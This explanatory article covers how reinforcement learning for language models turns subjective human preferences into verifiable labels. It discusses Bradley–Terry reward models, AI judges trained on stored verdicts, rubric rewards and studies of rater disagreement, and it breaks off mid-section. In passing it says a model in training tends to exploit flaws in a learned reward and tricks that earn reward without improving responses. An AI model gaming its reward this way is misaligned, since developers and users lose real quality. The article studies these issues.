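# What is lost when subjective preferences become verifiable labels for reinforcement learning

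## Preferences, labels and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a computer system produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it late in training, after a model has learned language and facts from a very large body of text. By then the model can answer the same request in many different ways, and the reward determines which answers it tends to give.

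The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed rule checks the output, typically against a stored answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. RLVR was developed on mathematics and programming, where an answer can be objectively right. Developers have since applied it to judgments of quality, taste and value by storing one preferred response per item and treating it as the correct answer, even though people may have disagreed about which response was better. This conversion must lose some information, but how much it loses, and whether the loss matters for the trained model, is less obvious.

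### Collecting preferences

Nobody can write down a formula for a good poem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, then asks who is president of the United States. Only the question about the president has a clear right answer. Yet most readers can pick a favourite poem, even if they could not explain their choice as a rule or write a better poem themselves.

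RLHF relies on that ability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. The contractors could pick the clip they preferred, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, and they took three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

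With language models, the unit is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses that raters compare. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 40 contractors. They ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Other projects use a graded scale. Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version without a tie, and notes that developers commonly reduce the grades to a binary signal before training.

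The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a rate the paper calls quite high. But this average doesn't show which comparisons have a settled answer. For two-way choices, the rate would be about the same if contractors split five to one on every pair or if they were unanimous on a little under half the pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

In an invented example, ten raters compare responses A and B to the same prompt. Five prefer A, three prefer B, and two call a tie, so the vote split is 5–3–2. The dataset keeps only the stored label "A", the single answer against which a program will later check a verdict. The field would also call "A" the majority label because it was the most common choice, although only half of the raters chose it.

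### The Bradley–Terry formula and RLHF

Votes cover only the pairs that raters saw, while training needs a grade for every new response. Developers therefore fit a reward model: a language model altered so that it outputs one number, a score, for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response wins the comparison. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

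P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The percentages depend only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. For each recorded choice, the training algorithm computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the winner, and it adjusts the model to lower the average. In the invented case, five of the eight raters who took a side chose A. If the training data include all eight votes, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 5/3, about 0.51, which gives A a probability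 of 62.5%. If the data include only the label "A", every increase in the difference improves the fit for this pair, and only the other pairs and the general restraints on training limit it. The formula can represent a divided vote, but whether the fitted scores reflect one depends on what the dataset kept.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are. They said they did this because people make mistakes at a constant rate. This treats the remaining disagreement as error, which is reasonable when a contractor misjudges a two-second clip but more debatable when readers prefer different poems.

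Once the reward model exists, the raters have no further part in training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm shifted the language model towards responses with higher scores. The algorithm also penalized the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want and optimizing hard for it tends to exploit its flaws.

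RLHF therefore does not faithfully record disagreement either. If A scores 0.51 higher than B, the difference may encode a 5–3 vote, but the algorithm at this stage optimizes for the higher score and does not try to reproduce the vote.

### Rewards that a program can check

RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking rule. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The response lists the eight primes, adds them step by step and puts 77 in a marked box. Without examining the steps, a short program compares the boxed number with the stored answer, 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

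The term "verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe. The recipe used about 30,000 prompts and gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. About half the prompts were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program can test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the smaller model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the larger model's stayed at 93.5%. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier. Much of the appeal of a rule-based check is that, within its domain, it takes little compute, gives consistent rewards and needs no learned estimate of quality.

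Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in that paper), scores each one, and makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The effect of an output's reward therefore depends on how it compares with the rewards of other outputs for the same prompt.

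Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with *ground truth* rewards. They changed the name because some tasks have no single true answer. Many different programs, for example, can pass the same unit tests. "Verifiable" means that an answer can be checked against a reference, even if the reference itself is not ground truth. This distinction hardly matters in arithmetic but is very important in other domains.

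In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined real exam questions and found that even in mathematics, only 60.3% of problems had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. They still assume that an expert has written an objectively correct reference answer, and look for a better way to compare responses with it.

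A preference pair has no such reference answer, but it does have a stored label, which is easy to match. Developers now commonly use these labels to train AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade responses, often after writing out some reasoning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach. Each training example holds a prompt, two responses and a "gold preference label". The judge writes its reasoning and ends with a verdict, which earns a reward of 1 if it equals the label and 0 if not. Hong and colleagues note that the permitted verdicts could include a tie or "unclear", but they allow only A and B in their own experiments.

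The same paper separates tasks with a plain criterion, such as whether code is correct, from tasks where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge picks and how it weighs them. Matching the label works well for the first kind but gives little guidance for the second, because the reward carries no information about why raters preferred a response. Judges that Hong and colleagues trained on the raters' written reasons were 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate on the subjective categories tested than judges trained on verdicts alone. So the label leaves out usable information, though this gain was again measured by agreement with stored preferences.

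### What a stored label can mean

The checkers for the prime-number problem and the preference pair both compare one short string with another, and a match shows only that the output equals the label. If a misprint had put 76 in the dataset instead of 77, the program would reward 76 and reject the correct answer, but anyone could find the error by redoing the sum. It is harder to say what would count as a misprint in the label "A", because that depends on what the label was supposed to mean, which datasets often leave unstated.

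The label may mean that A is the better response. This is a claim about quality, and even a unanimous panel can get it wrong, for instance when no rater catches a false statement in a fluent answer. A response can also be better than the alternative without being good. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often incorrect, because raters only preferred it to the alternative they were shown, and both may be wrong.

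Or it may mean that most people in some population prefer A. A survey could settle this once somebody has named the population. The InstructGPT contractors had passed a screening test and were not the customers who wrote the prompts. According to the paper, a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user intended. In the invented case, the claim is shaky even for the ten people in the room, because five is not a majority. A's share rises to 62.5% only when the two ties are removed.

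At minimum, the label means that one rater chose A on one occasion. Many datasets hold a single vote per pair, so their labels record nothing more. Drawing one of the ten raters at random would give the label "A" half the time, "B" 30% of the time, and a tie otherwise. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, acknowledged that its queries had no "unambiguous ground truth" and that labelers with a similar understanding of the task still disagreed significantly. The researchers matched their hired labelers' choices 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% expected from picking at random among the four texts.

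Whether such disagreement is a defect depends on the purpose of the labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters report their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one belief specified in the guidelines. A researcher studying views of hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones and can reasonably treat a dissenting vote as a slip. The three votes for B may be mistakes to correct if the ten raters were applying a written policy, but they are findings if the raters were reporting their own taste. The label "A" is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which task the raters were given.

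### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose an AI judge compares two responses and outputs "A, 80%". If the judge is rewarded for matching stored labels, the 80% is most naturally read as the predicted probability that its verdict matches the label. Researchers assess such forecasts by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% will match their labels.

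A judge's confidence in a label can differ from the share of people who agree with it. Suppose a survey of ten thousand people finds that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. If the stored label is the majority's choice, a well-informed judge should give "A" a probability of nearly 100%, since there is hardly any doubt about which side is larger, and it can still correctly represent that 40% of people prefer B. If the stored label is instead the vote of one person drawn at random from the ten thousand, the same judge should give "A" a probability of 60%. Calibrated confidence therefore estimates the split in opinion when labels are single votes but not when they are majority labels, and a reader who takes 99% confidence in a majority label for near-consensus will be badly misled.

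The ten raters leave real doubt about which response a wider population would favour. If that population were evenly divided, eight people who took a side would still give A five or more votes about 36% of the time. Hiring more raters would reduce that doubt and measure the disagreement among people more precisely, but the disagreement would remain.

A judge can also be uncertain when people agree. All ten raters might prefer A because they spotted an error in B that the judge cannot detect. If the judge outputs "A, 60%", that may still be an accurate measure of its own uncertainty. The remaining 40% reflects the judge's ignorance rather than disagreement among the raters.

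## How a preference is turned into a question with a checkable answer

Developers who want to use RLVR for matters of taste replace an open-ended task, such as writing a poem, with a narrower one whose answer is a letter, a number, or a yes or no. Some train an AI judge to pick the better of two responses, then use it to score another model's writing. Others give the same comparison task to the model that will do the writing. Still others break quality into a list of criteria and ask a yes-or-no question about each. In every case someone has to decide the right answers, or at least the right questions, before training starts, and the approaches differ in who decides and on what grounds.

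### Judges rewarded for the right verdict

In *J1* (2025), Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained two AI judges at Meta, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. They used GRPO and the usual reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the stored label and 0 otherwise.

The judges learned from 22,000 pairs of responses labeled without human raters. About 5,000 pairs came from MATH, a collection of competition problems with known answers. In each of these pairs, one response reaches the known answer and the other doesn't, so the known answer determines the label. The remaining 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of requests that people sent to a chatbot, most of which have no known answer. For these, a language model altered the request and responded to the altered version, and that response was labeled the worse one in the pair.

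Suppose a user asked for a funny toast for a sister's wedding, and the altered request asks for a toast for a colleague's retirement. The judge sees the original request with both toasts, and the label marks the wedding toast as better. Almost anyone would agree with that label, but it records how the researchers built the pair and doesn't reflect any split in people's votes. The reward probably teaches a judge to notice when a response misses the request. That skill is useful, but it differs from choosing between two good wedding toasts, one tender and one rude.

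AI judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore trained on every pair in both orders, and in one variant they gave the reward only if the judge was right both times. On pairs with an objectively correct answer, this variant raised the share that the smaller judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, while accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%.

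Another variant scores one response at a time from 0 to 10. No dataset records the correct scores, so the program compares the scores of the two responses and returns 1 if the response labelled as better has the higher score. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as scores of 6.1 and 6.0, because the reward depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, that distance gives the probability that a rater prefers A. Here it has no such meaning, so a developer cannot assume that a large gap indicates a strong preference.

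### How high agreement with human votes can go

Whitehouse and colleagues tested the judges on 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The larger judge matched 66.3% of the votes, up from 65.9% before this training. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the 0.4-point gain could be noise. On 12,700 pairs where one response is objectively correct, the same judge's accuracy rose much more, from 65.7% to 72.9%.

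One explanation is that the training data contained no examples of human taste. Another is that voters disagree. If a label is one person's vote, and 70% of similar people would have voted for A, a judge that picks A will match the label 70% of the time, and no judge can do better on such pairs. The highest possible score on the whole test is therefore the average percentage, across all pairs, of people who prefer the more popular option.

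The tables in *J1* compare models only with one another, so they don't show where this ceiling lies. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which allows a rough estimate. If they split about five to one on every pair, a perfect judge would match 84% of single votes. If they were unanimous on a little under half the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, it would match 73%. Any other pattern with the same agreement rate gives a ceiling between those two values. Visitors to a public website, who vote in more than a hundred languages and without shared guidelines, may well agree less often than screened contractors, which would lower their ceiling.

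The other scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The highest agreement with the votes in the comparison was 68.3%, from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model many times larger than the J1 judges, reached 76.5% on the correctness pairs but only 68.0% on the votes. The smaller J1 judge started well below these levels and improved by similar amounts on both tests, from 56.4% to 60.3% on votes and from 54.7% to 59.2% on correctness. So the recipe can raise agreement with human votes when a model starts low enough, even though none of its labels came from human votes. Only repeated votes on the same pairs could show whether the larger models are limited by disagreement among voters or by a shared blind spot.

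### Multiple-choice questions for the writer

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) avoids building and running a trained judge, which would be another large model. Instead, the model that will later do the writing learns to choose between two responses. The data are about 20,000 items from existing preference datasets, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A template presents the two responses in random order and asks which is better. The model reasons, then puts "A" or "B" in a marked box. A program adapted from one that checks mathematics answers gives a reward of 1 if the letter belongs to the chosen response and 0 if it doesn't.

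The researchers hoped that a model that learns to tell better writing from worse would also write better, so they tested the trained models on ordinary requests, including creative writing, chat and instructions with constraints. They compared the method with RLHF, using the same number of training samples and amount of computing for both.

When the model was trained only on multiple-choice questions, the text it produced after its reasoning stayed very short, presumably because a letter was enough to earn the reward. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues added some ordinary RLHF, with a weight of 0.1 in the objective. The model wrote full responses to a set of prompts one twentieth the size of the RLHF baseline's set, and a reward model scored them. The final method therefore still depends on a learned reward model to keep responses at a normal length, even though the paper presents multiple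 choice as a way around the weaknesses of such models.

The best result came from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 3.29 points higher over seven benchmarks than under RLHF (40.76 against 37.47). The two methods also used different prompts in that comparison, and when the prompts came from the same source, the gain was 1.75 points. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gained 2.30 points. A 14-billion-parameter model without built-in reasoning gained only 0.50 and improved on four of the seven benchmarks.

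The average also combines benchmarks with different scales. Two of them, AlpacaEval 2.0 and a creative writing test, account for nearly three quarters of the 3.29 points. Both use AI judges, which means much of the evidence for better writing is that another language model preferred it. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, the gain was 1.34 points. Responses under the two methods had similar lengths, so longer answers don't explain the difference.

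The preference labels alone do not explain the gain either. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the same triples with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the chosen text relative to the rejected text without asking the model to compare them. The average score was 33.77, about one point above the untrained model. Reasoning through comparisons seems to improve a model's writing, at least if the model already reasons at length.

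The researchers also dropped questions that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time and kept the rest, including those it never answered correctly. A math problem that a model always gets wrong is usually just hard, but a preference question may also have a mistaken label or one that reflects a minority's taste. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are mistakes, and that the model matches 700 of the sound labels more than 85% of the time but none of the mistaken ones that often. The filter then leaves 300 questions, and the share of mistaken labels rises from 5% to about 17%.

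Questions that the model always gets wrong have no immediate effect on training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a 0/1 checker gives GRPO no signal when every output in a group fails, because none of them beats the average. Questions affect training when some of the model's samples are right and others wrong, and the effect is strongest when the split is even. The model can learn to answer some of these questions. Others may be close calls for people too, and on those the reward pushes the model towards whichever response the dataset happened to mark as preferred.

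### Splitting quality into yes-or-no criteria

A verdict on a whole response hides the reasons for it. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, instead attaches a rubric to each prompt, a list of criteria with weights. An AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. In its simplest form, with v = 1 for a yes and v = 0 for a no, and with w as the weight of a criterion,

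reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the procedure to that project's science questions. An 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an assessment for each criterion, a program extracted a yes or a no, and the weighted result became the reward for a smaller model. A second version replaced each yes or no with an estimated probability that the response met the criterion, and used the same weights. A criterion the judge is unsure about can then count as 0.6 instead of 1, so the reward can reflect the judge's uncertainty.

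Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback (RLBFF), which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2025, uses a language model to extract principles from raters' written feedback. Each principle, such as whether a piece of code is readable, has a yes-or-no answer. A reward model then learns to predict whether a response satisfies a given principle. A developer can name the principle that matters for a particular use, which an ordinary reward model with a single overall score doesn't allow.

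A program can calculate a score from the answers to a rubric's questions, but it usually can't answer the questions itself, so Zhang and colleagues class rubric rewards as model-based rather than verifiable. Rubrics do make an evaluation easier to check in a narrower sense, because two people are more likely to agree on whether a response mentions side effects than on whether it is good.

The choice of criteria and weights can decide the outcome before any checking starts, however reliable those answers are. In an invented example, a woman asks whether to move her father, who has early dementia, into a care home. Response A recommends the move and explains why. Response B makes the case for both the care home and support at home, and leaves the decision to her. Two teams write rubrics with the same three criteria but different weights.

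| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Weight, team 1 | Weight, team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a clear recommendation | yes | no | 3 | 1 |
| Makes the case for each option | no | yes | 1 | 3 |
| States the costs correctly | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward for A** | | | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| **Reward for B** | | | **0.4** | **0.8** |

The teams agree on all six answers in the table but reward opposite responses. They disagree about whether an adviser should decide for people or help them decide, and each team builds its answer into the weights without stating it. Leaving out a criterion has the same effect. A team that never thought of the second row, and weighted the other two equally, would give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5. GRPO would then make recommendations like A's more common, and the training data would not record any dissenting view, because nobody was asked to compare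 the two responses.

### Whose priorities a judge follows

AI judges without a written rubric can also agree about a response's attributes while disagreeing about which response is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) asked 21 AI judges to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and caution. It excluded two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. When two of the remaining judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of a given attribute.

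In one case, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about a home workout they preferred, even though they saw the same differences between them. All 19 found response B more specific. Of the 19, 18 gave the same judgment on insight when the order of the responses was reversed, and all 18 found response A more insightful.

To measure each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the judge's overall choice from its attribute comparisons, with one weight per attribute. The weights were stable when refitted on different halves of the data, but they varied considerably between judges. One model in Google's Gemma family gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Datasets also differ. The labels in one tend to favour the wordier response, while those in another,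 which come from tests with checkable answers, tend to favour the terser one. A developer who picks a judge, or a dataset to train it on, therefore also picks a set of priorities, perhaps without knowing what they are.

Differences in priorities explain only part of the disagreement. The 85.9% is an average, and it counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Judges who preferred different responses agreed much less on some of the attributes that mattered most, with 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. Balanced guessing would give 50%. A small study with people found a pattern similar to the main result. On 21 selected cases, seven raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. With so few cases, chosen because models disagreed on them, the study can't show how common this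 pattern is.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from the labels of each target dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset with very obvious differences in style, and without it the average gain was 3.99 points. Changing the weights can therefore bring a judge closer to a dataset's priorities without changing how it compares individual attributes. The test can't show whether the new priorities are better, because it only measures agreement with each dataset's labels.

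Naming the criteria in a judge's instructions gives only limited control over how the judge weighs them. The researchers gave four judges a rubric with the six attributes that best predicted the target labels. Explicit weights on the same attributes worked better than the rubric for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. For one judge, the rubric raised accuracy but moved the judge's fitted weights further from the target. In the care home example, a team that writes down its three criteria but leaves the weighting to a judge will get the judge's weighting, which may differ from the team's.

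### What the developers of large models do

These methods have moved from research papers into the training of widely used models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, all from Chinese developers. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness and creativity. The survey adds that developers often only partly document these practices.

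The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training process that still uses simple rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to verify. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers replaced the reward models of RLHF, which output a single score, with the model itself. They prepared training data with rubrics, had the model grade responses, and used reinforcement learning to train its grading as well as its writing. According to the report, this takes only a small and varied set of human annotations, because the model can extend its own reasoning to new tasks. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it also means that the process uses fewer human judgments, so more depends on the people who wrote the rubrics and on what the model had already learned to favour.

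Moonshot AI published more detail about its procedure in *Kimi K2* (2025). For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranking them. Some rubrics express the company's general values for its assistant, some are meant to block tricks that earn reward without improving the response, and staff write others for particular kinds of request. The critic is allowed to weigh most of these rubrics against its own prior tendencies. The same freedom made the judges' priorities hard to control in *JudgeProfile*.

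The developers first trained the critic on a mixture of preference datasets. During reinforcement learning they kept updating it with results from tasks that have checkable answers, on the theory that this would also improve its judgment on subjective ones. In J1, the larger judge became much better at recognizing correct answers but hardly better at predicting human votes, which gives some reason to doubt that theory. But the two systems differ in too many ways for the J1 results to test it.

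Under one of Kimi K2's general rubrics, a response should give a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. Other rules ban opening compliments and sentences that praise the response itself, and the report explains that they also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". These rules are close to team 1's rubric in the care home example. The report acknowledges that they may favour responses that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and may discourage "appropriately cautious or multi-perspective responses", but it does not measure either effect.

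Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the judge model for the later Kimi K3 writes its own rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. They found no statement in the DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 or Kimi K3 reports about whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

### The case for conversion

Developers have good reasons to accept these losses. Zhang and colleagues object to learned reward models because labelling is expensive, they require extra computation, and a model in training tends to exploit superficial features that the reward model scores highly. A stored label is harder to exploit in this way, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" earns no extra reward for a longer or more flattering answer, and the label doesn't change during training. Rubrics offer weaker protection because an AI judge has to read the response and can be misled by it.

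Written criteria can also be inspected. Moonshot's developers could predict that their model might overstate its certainty because they could read the rule that would cause it. A single learned score contains no written rule to check, and people usually find such a bias only after the model has acquired it. Critics outside the company can also read the published rules and argue for removing a particular one. Converting preferences into written criteria may narrow the range of values in a reward, but it can also make hidden choices visible, provided that the developers publish the criteria and the judge follows them.

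Another argument for checkable verdicts is that they make it possible to train the reasoning that leads to them. Whitehouse and colleagues observed that their judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the responses against it. Zhang and colleagues found more distinct reasoning steps per thousand words after multiple-choice training than after RLHF, though they relied on a language model to count them. However, as Hong and colleagues explain, every word of the reasoning receives the same credit, so a judge that reaches the stored label through an irrelevant criterion is reinforced as much as one that found the decisive difference.

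Results on WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 collection of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, favour reasoning judges. The benchmark matches the two texts in each pair for correctness and length, so a judge cannot succeed by spotting errors or picking the longer text. Standard reward models agreed with the human preference 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that write out their reasoning first agreed 81.8% of the time.

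Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose language models that were only prompted to act as judges scored just 53.9%. Training to judge seems to matter too. If the labels were pure noise, no model could score much above 50%, so a score of 81.8% means that people's preferences between poems or stories follow patterns that a model can learn from the texts. A high score doesn't show how many people agreed with each label, or whether those who preferred the other text had reasons that a good judge should know.

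## What happens to disagreement when many raters become one label

Suppose ten raters compare two pairs of responses. All ten prefer response A in the first pair, but only six prefer A in the second. If the dataset keeps only majority labels, both pairs are labeled "A", and a judge receives the same reward for answering "A" on either one.

Majority voting works well when there is a right answer. If each of five raters independently recognizes the better response 70% of the time, their majority picks it about 84% of the time, and larger panels do better still. But if there is no right answer and 60% of readers simply prefer A, one rater chosen at random picks A 60% of the time, a panel of five picks it 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. In a dataset of 1,000 such pairs, about 400 labels would reflect the minority's preference with one rater per pair, compared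 with about 20 with panels of 101. If a project stores only majority labels, adding raters therefore removes nearly all evidence of the minority's preference.

Losing the record of disagreement matters most when the same people are outvoted every time. If 40% of readers like short answers and 60% like long ones, majority labels favour the long answer on every pair that differs only in length, so training on them never rewards brevity. If the dissenters change from pair to pair, most people get the answer they prefer most of the time, but the stored labels don't distinguish this case from the first.

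### How often raters disagree

Such losses used to be hard to study because public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or came with the votes combined. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual votes behind two of these datasets, with help from the people who built them. (The lead author, Michael Zhang of New York University, is not the Zhang of the Baidu study on multiple-choice training.) Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

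MultiPref contains about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four raters. The raters picked the better response or called a tie, and if they picked one, they said whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters. These raters scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred a preference from the difference in scores, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

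A pair of responses counts as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. The definition is fairly broad, since a 3–1 vote with one strong preference qualifies. In a narrower group, which makes up 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least two raters had significant preferences for opposite responses.

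Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They used a version that penalizes opposite strong preferences more heavily than small differences. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low for data that developers treat as a record of right answers.

The standard release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement among raters. This at least avoids teaching a model that the majority's preference is correct. But a developer who downloads the dataset sees more consensus than the raters showed, and a model trained on it is trained on fewer of the requests that divide people.

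### Why raters disagree

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other prints a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
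| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked how to discipline a pet physically, one response rejects the idea and the other lists methods | 16% | 0% |
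| Claimed inability | One response declines a garbled sum and the other guesses what it means | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two objections to the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Two answers that each name an unsuitable algorithm for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |

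Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Researchers already knew that raters favour longer responses on average, and a majority label turns that average preference into a rule. The 53-word answer about the necklace, which says the choice depends on the person's taste, suits some readers better than a 356-word list of factors. Safety and refusal style appear only in MultiPref, probably because that dataset took some prompts from a collection about harmful requests.

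When a request is unclear, two raters with the same taste may still choose different responses because they understood it differently. Asking the user what they meant could settle that, but no further information about the request would resolve a disagreement over which of two nonsense recipes is funnier.

### Could it be carelessness?

Some disagreement between raters could be error. Raters work quickly, get tired and click the wrong button, and majority voting exists to cancel such mistakes. If all readers truly agreed on every pair, but each of four raters picked the wrong response just under 12% of the time, about 39% of pairs would still show a split vote, the same as the share of diverging pairs in MultiPref.

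The hand-coded causes don't show how much disagreement comes from careless raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes, and errors contributed to only 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. However, the error category covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts or broken output, which some raters may miss and others forgive. A coder who reads only the two responses can't tell whether a rater misread the question or clicked the wrong button, so the share of cases involving carelessness could be higher than these percentages.

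The coding also covered only pairs where raters disagreed. Nearly any two responses differ in length or layout, and the coders might have found such differences just as often in pairs where everyone agreed. To show that length causes disagreement, they would also have had to code some of those pairs. The coders agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The samples were also small. If the shares rest on 50 pairs per dataset, sampling error alone gives the share attributed to errors a range of roughly 7% to 26% in MultiPref and 14% to 37% in HelpSteer2.

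Other evidence suggests that slips don't explain all the disagreement. Reward models built to predict a spread of opinion could tell from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would split raters. They couldn't have done this if slips fell on pairs at random. This isn't decisive, because raters may slip more often on long or technical responses, which would make slips predictable too.

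The individual votes allow a sharper test of why readers disagreed. If slips alone caused the disagreement, about one in six split votes would be two against two, and the rest would be three against one. On pairs where readers really were evenly divided, about 43% of split votes would be two against two. Anyone with the released data can count the split votes, but the test can't be run on a dataset that contains only majority labels.

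### What reward models learn from contested pairs

A reward model trained on majority labels could in principle still be less confident on contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every individual vote. The researchers then recorded the probability each model gave to the response it scored higher, using pairs the models had not seen. That probability is never below 50%, and a higher figure means the model is more confident.

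| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
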